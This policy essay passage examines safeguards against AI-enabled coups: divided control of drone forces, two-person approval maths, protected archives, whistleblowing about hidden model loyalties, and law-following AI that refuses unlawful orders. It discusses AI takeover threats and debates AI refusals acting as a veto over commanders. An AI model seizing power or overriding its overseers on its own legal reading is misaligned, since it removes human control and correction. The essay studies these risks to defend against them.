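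### Maintainers, power and supplies

One objection is that machines also depend on people who could strike, including those who repair the drones, load their weapons and keep the electricity on. According to RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, civilians own much of the computing and communications infrastructure that military command now relies on, and defence ministries do not directly control it.

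The Kapp Putsch of 1920 shows how strong this check can be. Right-wing troops took Berlin without a fight, but a general strike cut off much of the city's gas, water and electricity. Civil servants ignored the new government's orders, the central bank refused to give it money, and it fell in less than a week.

However, a strike needs time to work. Charged and loaded drones could arrest the members of a parliament in an afternoon, before any of the drones needed a mechanic. Armed machines could then guard the power stations and threaten the staff. Davidson and his co-authors also note that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a plotter would not have to automate a whole army. The objection therefore makes it doubtful that someone could rule for long with machines alone, but it is much less reassuring about the first few days.

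Another criticism, from a reader in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, was that preventing human coups is less valuable because a human takeover would also rule out some futures in which AI seizes power for itself. The reply was that a plotter would make an AI takeover easier, because he would have to trust the machines to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. This is persuasive, since the people best placed to supervise the machines are also the most likely to expose him.

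### Dividing authority over the force

A government can limit how much of its armed force any one person can control or any one fault can affect. It might give different commanders separate drones, run them on different companies' models, and forbid connecting them all to one control system. American governors already command their states' National Guard troops until the president calls them into federal service.

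*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical fully automated army in which thousands of officers each control a small part. An AI system receives a lawful order to connect the whole army to a single terminal. Anyone who held that terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire force. Law-following software would not prevent this, because the order is legal, so Congress would have to forbid the design in advance.

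Divided control slows large operations, since several headquarters have to agree and more people have to know the plan. Using several models also means more training and more kinds of fault. The combatant command that Hegseth has proposed for autonomous systems could speed up operations, but it would increase the risk of misuse if one headquarters ended up controlling most of the drones.

Torges observes that commanders have good reason to accept protection against hackers, because it secures their own control. But they tend to resist checks on their own orders, so it is unwise to leave those checks to the armed forces.

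### Two-person approval

Suppose an order to use armed machines inside the country needs two people's consent, and each would consent to an unlawful order with probability q = 0.1. If they decide independently, both will consent q² = 1 per cent of the time. If the second approver always follows the first, unlawful orders still get through 10 per cent of the time, and the extra signature is useless. Between these extremes, if the second approver copies the first on a share s of orders, the share that gets through is

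q[s + (1 − s)q].

With s = 0.5 this comes to 5.5 per cent, so copying half the time destroys half of the benefit.

A determined commander could also keep taking a refused order to other approvers. If ten different pairs considered the same unlawful order independently, the chance that at least one pair would consent is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 9.6 per cent. That is almost as bad as having one approver, so a refusal should be final or go automatically to someone outside the unit.

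When two people must approve an action, their independence matters more than the second signature. They should have different superiors, see the original evidence and record their answers before they learn each other's. A leader who can dismiss both of them, as Hegseth dismissed the Army's and Air Force's top lawyers, has largely removed the check. Two copies of the same model do not count as two approvers, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

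Two approvers also block more lawful orders than one would. If each independently and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, together they stop almost 10 per cent. People who have to approve too many orders start "rubber-stamping" them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts it. Two-person approval is therefore best kept for rare and grave orders, such as sending armed machines into one of the country's own cities.

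Nuclear weapons are a misleading model for preventing misuse by those who command AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, American doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations, and a decision to launch on warning of an attack may have to come within minutes. The two officers in a missile crew check that the order is genuine and turn their keys together, but nobody asks them whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this job, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

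Torges distinguishes verifying that an order came from the president, which guards against impostors, from checking the order itself, which protects everyone else from the president. The second check is hard to fit into the few minutes before missiles land. A plan to surround a parliament has no such deadline, so a lawful commander would lose very little by waiting several hours for a second opinion.

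### Records outside the chain of command

In November 1986, as investigators were investigating the secret sale of American weapons to Iran, Oliver North and John Poindexter deleted thousands of messages from the White House email system. Backup tapes that neither man controlled preserved many of the messages, which became important evidence.

Military AI systems could send a copy of every order, and of every change to who may give orders, to an archive that the commander cannot edit. The records of who may give orders may be more valuable, because they could reveal, months before any misuse, that someone was giving himself control over other officers' drones. Trump's dismissal of about 17 inspectors general suggests that the only copy would not be safe in one inspector general's office. A court or Congress's own auditors could hold another.

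Automatically copying military orders to an archive would hardly slow an operation, but a complete archive would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Encryption would reduce that risk, particularly if two institutions each held part of the key. Even a secure archive would mainly deter people who expect to face an investigation, and someone who thinks he will soon control the courts would have less to fear from it.

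### Protected reporting by staff

An engineer who notices something strange in an AI system's training data might know about a hidden loyalty that every official test missed. She needs a way to report it without losing her job or revealing secrets to a journalist.

Employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the committees received it about six weeks after its author filed it. A better law would let cleared staff go straight to the committees if their superiors missed a deadline.

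Whistleblower protection is patchier at the companies. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer with a security clearance also needs a lawful way to discuss classified work.

Each reporting channel increases the number of people who know a secret, and some complaints will be mistaken or malicious. Reporting is also far too slow to stop a coup already under way. It is most useful while the system is being built, and it will become less useful if AI does so much of the engineering that few people are left to notice anything.

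### Access for more than one branch of government

When the NSA examines a new model before its release, the executive branch learns what the model can do. Congress and the courts could then be overseeing the executive branch with weaker tools than it has. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups so that no single group has exclusive access.

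Congress dealt with a similar imbalance in 1974. During a fight with Richard Nixon over spending, it created the Congressional Budget Office so that it would no longer depend on the president's figures. Without needing control of any weapon, a comparable office for AI could test the models that the Pentagon uses, check them for hidden loyalties and help committees read large numbers of records.

Giving congressional staff access to a model creates more places from which it could be stolen, and legislators' offices are not known for tight security. Staff could work with the model at a secure government site instead of receiving its weights. Congressional testing might also delay deployment by weeks if the Pentagon had to wait for the results. Running the tests during deployment would avoid most of that delay, but testers might then find a serious fault only after troops had begun using the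 model.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose restoring the human check on illegal orders by building it into the software. They want AI agents in government to serve their users only within the law and refuse to break it even when ordered to. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". Such an agent would not fear prison as a human official might, so it would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

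*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI agent had done the same in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue. The paper argues that the government should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it such power.

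Officers could object, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic's limits, that letting a model refuse to help takes decisions away from an elected president's commanders. Commanders can be court-martialed for their orders, but there is no equivalent way to hold a program accountable. A model may also lack the facts it needs. An attack on a hospital is usually a war crime, but it can be lawful if enemy troops are firing from the building and have ignored a warning. If a model refused to help because it lacked those facts, soldiers could be killed.

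Letting a model refuse an order does not put software in command as long as there are enough people to do the job instead. The commander can still give them the job, and they have their own duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. In a fully automated army, however, a model's refusal would amount to a veto. This is a strong argument for keeping some human units, whatever the machines can do.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as lawful, perhaps within minutes. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a general orders an automated corps to secure the Capitol and gives the AI an authentic memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch. The memorandum calls the deployment lawful. The AI finds the memorandum's reasoning unsound, but does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. The AI may be helping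 a coup if it obeys, but if it refuses, it has put its own reading of the law above that of the responsible officials.

Official legal opinions can be wrong. In 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defined torture so narrowly that its opinion permitted brutal interrogations, and it withdrew the opinion two years later. But a model that trusted only its own judgement might reach a bizarre conclusion, and every copy of it might act on that conclusion at once.

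O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule. This would tie the AI to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. They also ask whether Congress could require AI agents to reject a president's interpretation of the law, since presidents can set interpretations for the executive branch. They suggest sending disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, so that no single judge could redirect every government AI agent. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at an August 2025 workshop, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

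A short list of forbidden actions would be easier to apply quickly than the whole law. It might cover using force against the legislature or the courts, stopping an election, and attacking peaceful protesters. The model would refuse these orders until a judicial panel approved them, and would leave ordinary combat decisions to the commander and the military lawyers. A plotter could still describe his coup as a rescue, like Davidson's general, but he would have to convince judges whom he had not chosen.

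Developers may not be able to make such refusals dependable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether the proposal is technically feasible. A model that obeys the law during a test may not do so in use. Present models differ widely even on simpler requests. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models in a recent test by the company Vals AI identified military targets when asked. Refusals should therefore supplement human approvers rather than replace them.

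Suppliers are unlikely to add trained refusals to military models unprompted, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic made such refusals a legal risk. Congress could change that by requiring a short list of refusals in every military model. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, has already asked lawmakers to include broader limits on military AI in the 2027 defence bill.
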